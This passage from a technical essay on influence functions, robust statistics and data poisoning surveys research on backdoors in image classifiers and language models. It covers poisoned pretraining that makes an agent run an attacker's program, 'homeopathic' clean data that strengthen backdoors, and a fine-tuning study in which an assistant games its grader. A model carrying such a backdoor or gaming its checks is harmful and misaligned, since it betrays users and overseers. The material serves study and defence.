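The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, so that $\nabla L(\hat\theta) = 0$. It also assumes that the minimum is unique, so that "the new minimum" refers to a single point that moves smoothly with $t$, and that $H$ is invertible.

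The mean of the lengths 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 1000 meets all three conditions. The formula predicts that removing the 1000 lowers the mean by $792.04/5 = 158.4$. It actually falls by 198.0, because four points remain instead of five. With 50,000 points, the approximation would be off by 0.002%.

### A Hessian without an inverse

The two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$ has the Hessian

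$$H = \begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 2uv-1\\ 2uv-1 & u^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $u=v=1$ every entry of $H$ is 1, so its determinant is zero and it has no inverse. This happens because every point on the curve $uv=1$ is a minimum, with zero loss.

We now add a second example with correct output 2 and a small weight $t$. Its gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(-1,-1)$, so both rows of $H\Delta = -t\nabla\ell_z$ become $\Delta u + \Delta v = t$. This equation determines only the sum of the two changes, so $\Delta u$ can take any value if $\Delta v = t - \Delta u$. The prediction $uv$ still changes by $t$ to first order, because its first-order change is $\Delta u + \Delta v$.

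The change in predictions for other inputs may not be determined. Take a linear model $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and train it only on the input $(1,1)$. With squared loss, its Hessian also has all entries 1. The prediction at $(1,1)$ again changes by $t$, but the prediction at $(1,0)$ changes by $\Delta\theta_1$, which the equation does not determine. Gradient descent from the current parameters would split the change evenly between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, but from another starting point it could reach different parameters.

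Models that can fit every example have a worse problem. The line $y=x$ fits the five good points from the earlier polynomial example. Add the bad point $(2.5, 10)$ with a weight of one in a million. The global minimum moves to the curve through all six points, because that is now the only polynomial with six coefficients and zero loss, and the prediction at $x=6$ jumps from 6 to $-634$. Any smaller positive weight would cause the same jump, so the influence of the new point is infinite. Once the curve fits the bad point, small changes in the point's weight don't move the curve, so the point's influence is zero.

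This defeats the classical use of the influence function. The jump occurs even with Huber's loss, the biweight and the β-divergence with a fixed noise level, all of which cap the pull of an outlier.

### Two repairs

The usual repair is *damping*, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $H$. At $u=v=1$ with $\lambda=0.01$, the damped formula predicts that $uv$ changes by $0.995\,t$, close to the correct $t$. But in a direction with curvature $c$, damping replaces the factor $1/c$ by $1/(c+\lambda)$. For $c=0.001$ that is 91 instead of 1,000, so in nearly flat directions the result depends mostly on $\lambda$.

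Damping may also not help if training stopped early. At $u=v=\tfrac12$ the curvature along the line $u=v$ is $-0.25$, so the formula wrongly predicts that more weight on an example with target output 1 would push the network's output further below 1. Adding 0.01 leaves the curvature negative. Researchers therefore often replace $H$ with the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's output and ignores the curvature of the network itself. Here it gives a curvature of $+0.5$, so the prediction has the correct sign.

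The size of the Hessian $H$ is another obstacle. For ResNet-50, $H$ has about $6.5\times10^{14}$ entries, so people approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient without computing the full matrix.

### Comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang (2017) brought the formula to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, its predictions closely matched the effect of removing an image and retraining. They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. Training had not converged and the Hessian was not positive definite, so they used a damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was still 0.86. This was a mild test, because the network had fewer than half as many parameters as training images.

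*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested larger networks, but began with one small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. This network had one hidden layer of five units and classified irises from four measurements. With weight decay, the rank correlation between the formula's estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, and even with damping the correlation was only 0.508. When the hidden layer was widened from 8 to 50 units, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

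*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano et al., 2023) repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth, so the earlier fall may have been partly chance. But it retrained only the last layer. Fitting one layer on top of fixed features is a convex problem, so this version may have removed the difficulty the experiment was meant to measure. On MNIST, it too found that the formula did much worse for larger networks.

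On CIFAR-10, Basu and colleagues compared the formula's estimates with the results of retraining for the 40 most influential training images. The table gives the rank correlations between the two for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a typical loss.

| Network | Highest loss, weight decay | Typical loss, weight decay | Highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
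| VGG13 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

With only 40 images, chance alone can easily shift a rank correlation by 0.16, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Still, weight decay clearly doesn't help every network. The correlations also depend on the choice of test image.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the correlations between influence estimates and retraining results were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But the retraining results were themselves unreliable. Two more passes through the complete training set changed the loss on one of these test images by 0.679. The effect of removing one image out of more than a million would be hard to detect against a change that large.

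### What the damped formula estimates

If the formula does not predict retraining, it might still be a good estimate of something else. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between the two into five parts:

1. Retraining from a new start can reach a different minimum from retraining that continues from the current parameters.
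2. Damping holds the parameters near their current values, and retraining does not.
3. If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula is a linear approximation.
5. Software computes the product with $H^{-1}$ only approximately.

The last two are calculation errors. The first three are differences between what the formula measures and what retraining measures, and they accounted for most of the gap in the neural networks tested.

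Bae and colleagues then wrote down the quantity that the damped Gauss–Newton formula does approximate, the *proximal Bregman response*. If training ended at $\theta_s$ and the loss is squared error, it is the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\tfrac12\big(f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\theta_s}(x_i)\big)^2 \;-\; \frac1n\,\ell_z(\theta) \;+\; \frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term keeps the network's predictions on the training data as they are, whether or not they are right. The second increases the loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta_s$. The resulting network has partly unlearned $z$ and otherwise changed as little as possible.

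One experiment deleted 20 random training images from MNIST, one at a time, and compared the formula's estimates with the effect on test loss. The table gives the rank correlations between the two.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from current parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
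| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations with retraining are lower than those Basu and colleagues reported, perhaps because a randomly chosen image usually has less effect than a highly influential one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the same reinterpretation for language models.

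Bae and colleagues argue that the response is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It is less useful for judging the harm from poisoned data. Suppose outliers have pushed training into the worse of two valleys, as in the earlier example where the global minimum jumped from $-1$ to $+1$. Retraining from a new start might reach the better valley, but the response cannot show this because it keeps the parameters and predictions close to their current values.

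### Differentiating through training

Another approach does without the minimum and differentiates the training procedure itself. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after step $t$ change as we reduce the weight of one example. Near a minimum with curvature $c$ in some direction, if $g$ is the example's gradient there and $\eta$ the step size, then

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\eta c)\,r_t + \eta g, \qquad r_T = \frac gc\Big(1-(1-\eta c)^T\Big),$$

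starting from $r_0=0$. As the number of steps $T$ grows, this approaches $g/c$, the classical formula in one dimension. It gets there quickly where the curvature is large and slowly where it is small, just as a linear model learns shared patterns before quirks. In a completely flat direction $r_T$ equals $\eta Tg$, which is finite after any finite amount of training, so no inverse is necessary.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that the classical formula approximates this derivative after long enough training, under conditions that do not include convexity. The paper also treats the trained network as a random draw, because its starting parameters and the order of the data are random. An example can then matter without changing the average prediction, and a score based on averages would miss it. In a small regression problem, removing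 one data point hardly moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between training runs.

The order of the data can also change an example's score. *f-INE* (2025) found that the same training example received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed this randomness by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then computed the derivative exactly by working backwards through every training step. To test its predictions, they dropped random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods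 did no better than guessing.

This is strong evidence that a derivative can predict the effect of removing data from a deep network. But it predicts what would have happened in one particular run, and its accuracy declines as more data are removed, noticeably at 20%. Explaining one prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, so explaining all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test predictions would require the computation of at least 30,000 training runs. Many standard training procedures also respond too erratically to small changes in the data weights, so Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes had to modify the procedure or leave the first few hundred steps out of the calculation.

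### Better estimates of the classical formula

Part of the trouble was numerical error. EK-FAC, a popular approximation for large networks, treats each layer separately. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, start from EK-FAC and refine the product with $H^{-1}$ over several hundred steps. In many settings, the refined estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the results of retraining. For a convolutional network, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.6 when they also averaged over several trained networks. They found that directions of low curvature, which damping affects most, are essential to good estimates.

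*Bayesian influence functions* avoid the Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, draw many random parameter settings near the trained network, favouring those with low training loss, and record the losses on a training example and a test example. The influence is minus the covariance of the two,

$$-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_z(\theta),\,\ell_{\text{test}}(\theta)\big).$$

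If the Hessian is invertible and there are plenty of data, the draws are roughly normal with covariance $H^{-1}$ (for the total loss), and the expression reduces to the classical formula. The covariance still exists when the Hessian is not invertible. In retraining tests, the method matched the best classical approximations. However, it is hard to draw such settings accurately for a deep network, and the user must choose how far the draws may stray from the trained network, a choice that plays much the same role as damping.

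*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) used these functions to track influence during the training of a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. At first, the example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow", because the network was learning to separate animals from plants. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, "dog" made "sparrow" harder to learn. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the change of sign. A single influence score for the finished network can therefore hide the fact that an example helped at one stage and hurt at another.

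### A controlled test on language models

People often want to know which texts taught a language model something. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether influence scores can identify these texts, using GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For a certain grammatical construction or fact, they trained one model with the sentences containing it and another with every such sentence they could find removed. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, then checked whether the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

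The scores measured how much more a sentence supported the right answer than a wrong one. For the construction "there are" with a quantifier, as in "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the construction in the largest model trained on general text. The best result was about 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best result was 35%, compared with 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia.

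Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Retraining without the sentences about a fact lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the models had probably learned many facts from scattered evidence. This suggests that the high ranking of indirectly relevant sentences is not simply an error in the method.

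K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent of the three approximations that Sindlinger and colleagues compared, but a plain keyword search found the reflexives perfectly. They trained each model only once and did not remove the top-ranked sentences to see whether the answers changed. Their test therefore shows whether high-scoring text is relevant, which is not quite the same as whether the scores predict the effect of removing it.

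### One bad example or five hundred

Influence scores are good at finding isolated labelling errors. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss. People checking the emails in this order would find the errors faster than people starting with the highest losses. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) used a related score for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the 20% of images ranked highest by this score contained 94.1% of the wrong labels.

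The same derivatives can guide an attacker. Koh and Liang used them to make invisible changes to training images. They attacked a classifier that told dogs from fish, which they had trained by retraining only the last layer of a large network. For 57% of the test images they targeted, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction.

The newer use of the influence function therefore largely works again for small random removals from a known training run and for isolated errors. But the classical use still does not work, because scores for the examples already in a data set do not bound the effect that a new example could have.

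Even in a convex model, an exact derivative can fail to reveal a coordinated attack. Suppose $m$ identical poisoned examples train a linear model to output 1 whenever a mark is present. With squared loss and a penalty of strength 5 on the mark's weight, the model learns the weight $m/(m+5)$, which is 0.99 for $m=500$. The derivative with respect to $m$ is then $5/505^2$, or about 0.00002 per example. Summing this influence over all 500 examples predicts that removing them would lower the weight by about 0.01, but the weight would actually fall from 0.99 to zero.

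## Why can a model with low average error still be compromised?

Classical robust statistics measures harm by how far an estimate moves. For a linear model this is a sensible measure, because accurate coefficients limit the error on every input. If the true coefficients are $\theta^*$ and the estimate is $\hat\theta$, then

$$|\hat\theta\cdot x - \theta^*\cdot x| \le \lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert .$$

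When the coefficients are off by 0.1 in total, the prediction at an input of length 10 is off by at most 1, even if an attacker chose the input.

Nobody knows the true parameters of a network, so developers measure its average error on test data. In a linear model, a low average error also limits the error at every input, provided that the data vary in every direction. Let $\lambda$ be the minimum, over all vectors $v$ of length 1, of the average of $(v\cdot x)^2$ on the clean inputs. If the predictions of $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ differ by $e$ in mean square, then $\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le e/\lambda$, so the error at an input of length $R$ is at most $R\sqrt{e/\lambda}$. With $e=0.01$, $\lambda=1$ and $R=10$, this bound is again 1.

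With $\lambda=0$ there is no limit. Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean image. Its weight could be a million without changing any prediction on clean data, so whoever supplies the first images with a bright corner determines that weight.

### Two models with the same test error

In a network the gap between average error and worst error is much wider. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean inputs and let $A$ be the set of inputs that carry an attacker's trigger, with $P(A)=0$. Take any model $f$ and define

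$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's label} & \text{if } x\in A,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The two models differ only on inputs that have probability zero under $P$, so they have the same expected error for any loss function and the same score on clean test sets of any size. But $g$ gives the attacker's label to every triggered input.

If clean inputs contain the trigger by chance with probability $p$, the error rates of $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $p$. If $p is one in a million, a test set of 10,000 images has a 99% chance of containing no trigger.

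This proof matters only if a network can compute $g$, and one extra ReLU unit can be enough. If the corner pixel is never brighter than ½ in clean images, we can add $c\max(0,\,x_{\text{corner}}-\tfrac12)$ to the score of one class. This term is zero on every clean image, and with a large $c$ it makes the network predict that class when the corner is bright.

### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when such a $g$ is available. They study two-class problems where some classifier of the chosen type labels all clean data correctly. The learner picks any classifier with no training errors. The attacker adds a trigger to some examples of one class and labels them as the other.

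Their central quantity is the *memorization capacity*, the largest number of separate sets of inputs that a type of classifier can label in every possible way while agreeing with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1. They prove that a backdoor is possible if this capacity is at least 1 for the sets that the attacker's triggers can produce, and impossible under their definition of success if it is 0.

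A linear classifier's capacity can be positive or zero, depending on the clean data. If inputs have 784 pixels but clean images vary in only 700 independent directions, the capacity is at least 84, one for each unused direction. If the clean data fill a solid convex region, the capacity is 0.

More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even without gaps in the data. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label changes 4 times over that range, and the learner allows up to 20 changes. Giving a single point the wrong label takes at most two spare changes, so the 16 spare ones provide a capacity of at least 8. A network that can fit random labels on 50,000 images has a lot of this spare capacity.

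To make the backdoor work on all but a share $\alpha$ of triggered inputs, with failure probability $\delta$, it is enough to add a number of poisoned examples of order

$$\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha},$$

where $V$ is the model's VC dimension. The number of clean examples does not appear. The poisoned share can therefore shrink towards zero as clean data accumulate, and the attack still works.

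For large networks, though, the formula overestimates how much poison the attacker needs. A network that can fit any labels on its training set has a $V$ at least as large as that set, so the formula gives a required number of poisoned examples larger than the training set itself. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can suffice, under conditions on the data and the training procedure. If clean data do not vary in the direction the attacker uses, the poisoned linear model makes exactly the same predictions on clean data as the unpoisoned one. They did not study whether a defender would notice the example.

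### Backdoors in convolutional networks

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave one of the first demonstrations on convolutional networks. They trained a small network on MNIST digits plus extra copies of some images, with a trigger added in the corner and the label changed to the next digit up. The network's error on clean test images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of an ordinary network, but it gave over 99% of triggered images the attacker's label. Some filters in its first layer detected the trigger.

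They also trained a detector of American traffic signs. It classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits when the signs carried a sticker-sized trigger, while average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% without a backdoor. The trigger also worked outside the data set. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

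Part of the backdoor's effect survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

Gu and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker, a company that trains a network for a customer and can therefore choose the data, the step size and every other setting. They report that the attack succeeded on MNIST when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, a level of contamination that Hampel would have considered ordinary.

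### How many documents poison a language model?

Someone who plants text on the web controls far less than 10% of a language model's training data. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training documents that are poisoned or on their number. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

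The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

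However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and these pretrained models had not yet been trained to act as assistants. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not determine whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the rest of training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used three stages of clean training to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by writing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

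One trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request. With this trigger and the more effective of two kinds of poison, the success rate for the largest model was 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The final rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The other trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The largest model reached only 10.5% with that trigger.

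Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one response contained the command. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who gets many tries, but it does not give the chance that a single response contains the command. If that chance is $p$ and the responses are independent, at least one of 32 contains the command with probability $1-(1-p)^{32}$, which is about 93% when $p$ is 8%. The reported 92.7% could therefore come from an average rate per response as low as about 8%, if the rate was the same on every prompt, or as high as about 93%, if the command appeared every time on some prompts and never on the others.

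Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. No poisoned model wrote the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger.

This second study only weakly supports the idea that a fixed number of documents is enough. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues also tried lower poison rates, with one training run at each. Success fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. The slight rise at the end is probably noise. Because the corpus stayed the same size, the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. But 2,500 documents had much less effect here than 250 did for gibberish, so "about 250" seems to apply to one simple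 behaviour rather than to language models in general.

### Why a shrinking fraction gives no protection

Classical error bounds shrink with the contamination fraction $\varepsilon$. For normal data and small $\varepsilon$, the worst bias of the median is about $1.25\,\varepsilon$ standard deviations, or two millionths of a standard deviation at $\varepsilon = 0.00016\%$. Even the weakest bound for the filter is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

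The earlier linear model shows how both results can hold at once. In that model, $m$ marked examples and a penalty of strength 5 added to the summed loss gave the mark a weight of $m/(m+5)$. If no clean example has the mark, this weight does not depend on the number of clean examples, because an example without the mark contributes nothing to the loss gradient for that weight.

Dilution does work if the penalty grows in proportion to the data, as it does when one fixes the penalty on the *average* loss. The table has 250 poisoned examples throughout. In the last column, the penalty is 5 for 10,000 clean examples and grows in proportion to their number.

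| Clean examples | Contamination fraction | Worst bias of the median | Weight on the mark, fixed penalty | Weight on the mark, growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 0.031 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 0.00031 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 0.0000031 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

Gradient descent without a penalty behaves like the fixed case. If each poisoned example closes 1% of the gap between the mark's weight and 1, the weight after 250 of them is $1-0.99^{250}=0.92$, however many clean examples come in between. Souly and colleagues similarly suggest that a model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data to learn the attack. In a real network, however, clean examples move the parameters that the backdoor uses, which may be why further clean training weakened it.

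None of this contradicts the classical theorems, which bound the error in a mean or in coefficients that the clean data determine. Clean data never contain the trigger, so they don't determine the weight a model gives it. The average error also stays small, as the theory predicts, because triggered inputs have almost no weight in the average. A guarantee against backdoors has to cover a stated number of examples and a particular prediction, as certificates do.

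### When clean data strengthen the poison

In the classical theory, adding clean data lowers $\varepsilon$ and so tightens the bound. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data makes a backdoor much stronger.

Their simplest case uses MNIST, with 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, all with a white trigger patch and the label 7. The training data also include correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. A network can fit all of this data by ignoring the patch and labeling every digit from 0 to 4 as 7. When the patch was added to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the trained network labeled only 9.8% of them as 7.

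Clarke and colleagues then added 9,000 images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch and with correct labels. Now only the patch separates the images labelled 7 from the others, and the figure rose to 60.5%. At most 0.3% of test images without the patch came out as 7. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the contrast mattered and not the amount of data. (Patched digits from 0 to 4 nearly always came out as 7 with or without the clean data. What the clean data did was to spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never touched.)

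A copy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, was instructed to answer only in German and wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German, even after many more training steps. But a copy trained on these lists and 100,000 others that the original model had written for other users gave German answers to 72.0% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the other prompts.

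Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression. Give the task (writing lists of numbers) a weight $u$ and the trigger a weight $v$. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones of the same kind, training minimises

$$n_p(u+v-1)^2 + n_c u^2 + a u^2 + c v^2 ,$$

where $a$ and $c$ are penalties and $a$ is much smaller, because the task takes up far more of the text than a name does. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

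$$v = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+n_c)} .$$

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the effect on it is $v$. With the illustrative values $a=50$, $c=1{,}500$ and $n_p=5{,}000$, $v$ is only 0.03 without clean data, because the weight $u$ is penalized less and accounts for nearly all of the effect on poisoned examples. $v$ rises to 0.37 with 1,000 clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000.

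The same thing can happen with a smaller total amount of poison. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 970 examples. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the test that graded its work, under a prompt that asked for this. When all the examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the examples were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the figure was 15.7%.

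The clean data had its full effect only when it closely resembled the poison, and general instruction data had no such effect on the German backdoor. Even with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. At very low poison rates, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments only fine-tuned two small language models, so it is unclear how often this happens in pretraining. Still, Clarke and colleagues have shown that testing suspicious data alone can miss its effect in a mixture.

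*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses backdoors in high-dimensional ridge regression and finds that poisoning a larger share of the training data can strengthen the model's response to the trigger when the trigger used in training is weak, but can reduce it when that trigger is strong.

### Clean training data and altered inputs

An attacker may not need to change the training data. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong.

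Suppose a linear classifier has $d$ weights, each either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and the $d$ numbers in a clean input are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score $w\cdot x$ then has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt d$. Adding 0.05 to each number with a positive weight and subtracting 0.05 from each number with a negative weight changes each number by a twentieth of its standard deviation, but every change raises the score. Together they raise it by $0.01\times0.05\times d$, which is $0.05\sqrt d$ times the score's standard deviation.

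| Numbers in the input | Shift of the score from aligned changes | Typical shift from random changes of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 2.8 | 0.05 |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour image) | 19 | 0.05 |

This is another form of the $\sqrt d$ problem, in which many small coordinated errors add up while random ones cancel. The nearest input with a different label lies at Euclidean distance $|w\cdot x|/\lVert w\rVert$, so *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives $|w\cdot x|\ll\lVert w\rVert$ as the condition for small adversarial changes to exist.

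Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on a logistic regression model that tells 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images, but it rose to 99% when they changed every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in a direction chosen from the model's weights. People can still read the altered images. On photographs, a change of 0.007 per pixel was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network.

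Robust estimation would not have helped here, because the training data contained no outliers. Even a perfect estimate of the best linear classifier has this weakness. The first inequality above bounds the distance between the estimated and the true *linear* score, but the true label of a handwritten 3 is not determined by any linear score.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, and the paper found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses more of these regions than a path in a random direction. So deep networks may be vulnerable for a different reason than the arithmetic that explains the vulnerability of linear classifiers.

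### Robust statistics and distributionally robust optimisation

The usual mathematical framework for trouble after training is *distributionally robust optimisation*. It chooses the parameters that do best under the worst distribution $Q$ in some neighbourhood $\mathcal B$ of the training data:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal B}\ \mathrm{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,x)] .$$

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, contrast this with robust statistics, which they write as

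$$\min_\theta\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal R}\ \mathrm{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,x)] ,$$

where $\mathcal R$ contains the distributions that the data might have had before contamination. The difference lies in who moves last. In robust statistics the damage has already happened, so the statistician can look for the most favourable way to undo it. In distributionally robust optimisation the world may change after the model is fixed, so the statistician prepares for the least favourable change.

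Robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization can move an estimate in opposite directions on the same data. Suppose the data are the lengths 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 1000, the loss is squared error, and both methods consider every distribution that leaves out one point and weights the other four equally. Robust statistics leaves out the 1000 and estimates 9.95. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst-case expected loss over these distributions. The worst case leaves out 10.1, so the estimate is the mean of the other four, 257.4, which is further from 10 than the ordinary mean of 207.96.

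If the 1000 comes from a misplaced decimal point, the second answer is badly wrong. But if it is a rare, genuine case that may become more common once the model is in use, it is a mistake to leave it out.

For adversarial examples, the opponent moves the inputs instead of reweighting them. If it can change each input number by up to $s$, it can reduce a linear classifier's margin $y\,w\cdot x$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, by as much as $s\sum_i|w_i|$. Training on the reduced margin therefore discourages spreading the decision over many weights. *Adversarial training* does something similar for networks by training them on altered inputs generated along the way. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, it cut the error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

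That protection depends on correct training labels. If an attacker has relabelled some images, adversarial training teaches the network to give the false label to nearby inputs as well. An opponent that reweights the data puts more weight on examples the model fits badly. Early in training, these include many of the mislabelled examples that a trimmed loss would drop. Blanchet and colleagues describe the two approaches as fundamentally different philosophies. When a model is trained on untrusted data and then used on untrusted inputs, a high loss on a single example is not enough to determine which one to apply.

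## Can corrupted examples be found in the network's own features?

A loss is a single number per example, but a network's hidden layers output hundreds or thousands more, called *features*. If the feature vectors of poisoned images form a small group far from the rest, robust statistics has tools for finding those images.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a defence on this idea:

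1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each label, collect the features of the images with that label from a late layer, and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these features vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its feature vector's component along $v$.
5. Delete the highest-scoring images in each class, one and a half times as many as the most one expects to be poisoned, and retrain from scratch.

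The score has the same form as Sever's, but uses features instead of gradients. Computing it separately for each label keeps ordinary differences between classes from affecting it. For example, the poisoned images labelled "bird" might be planes with a trigger.

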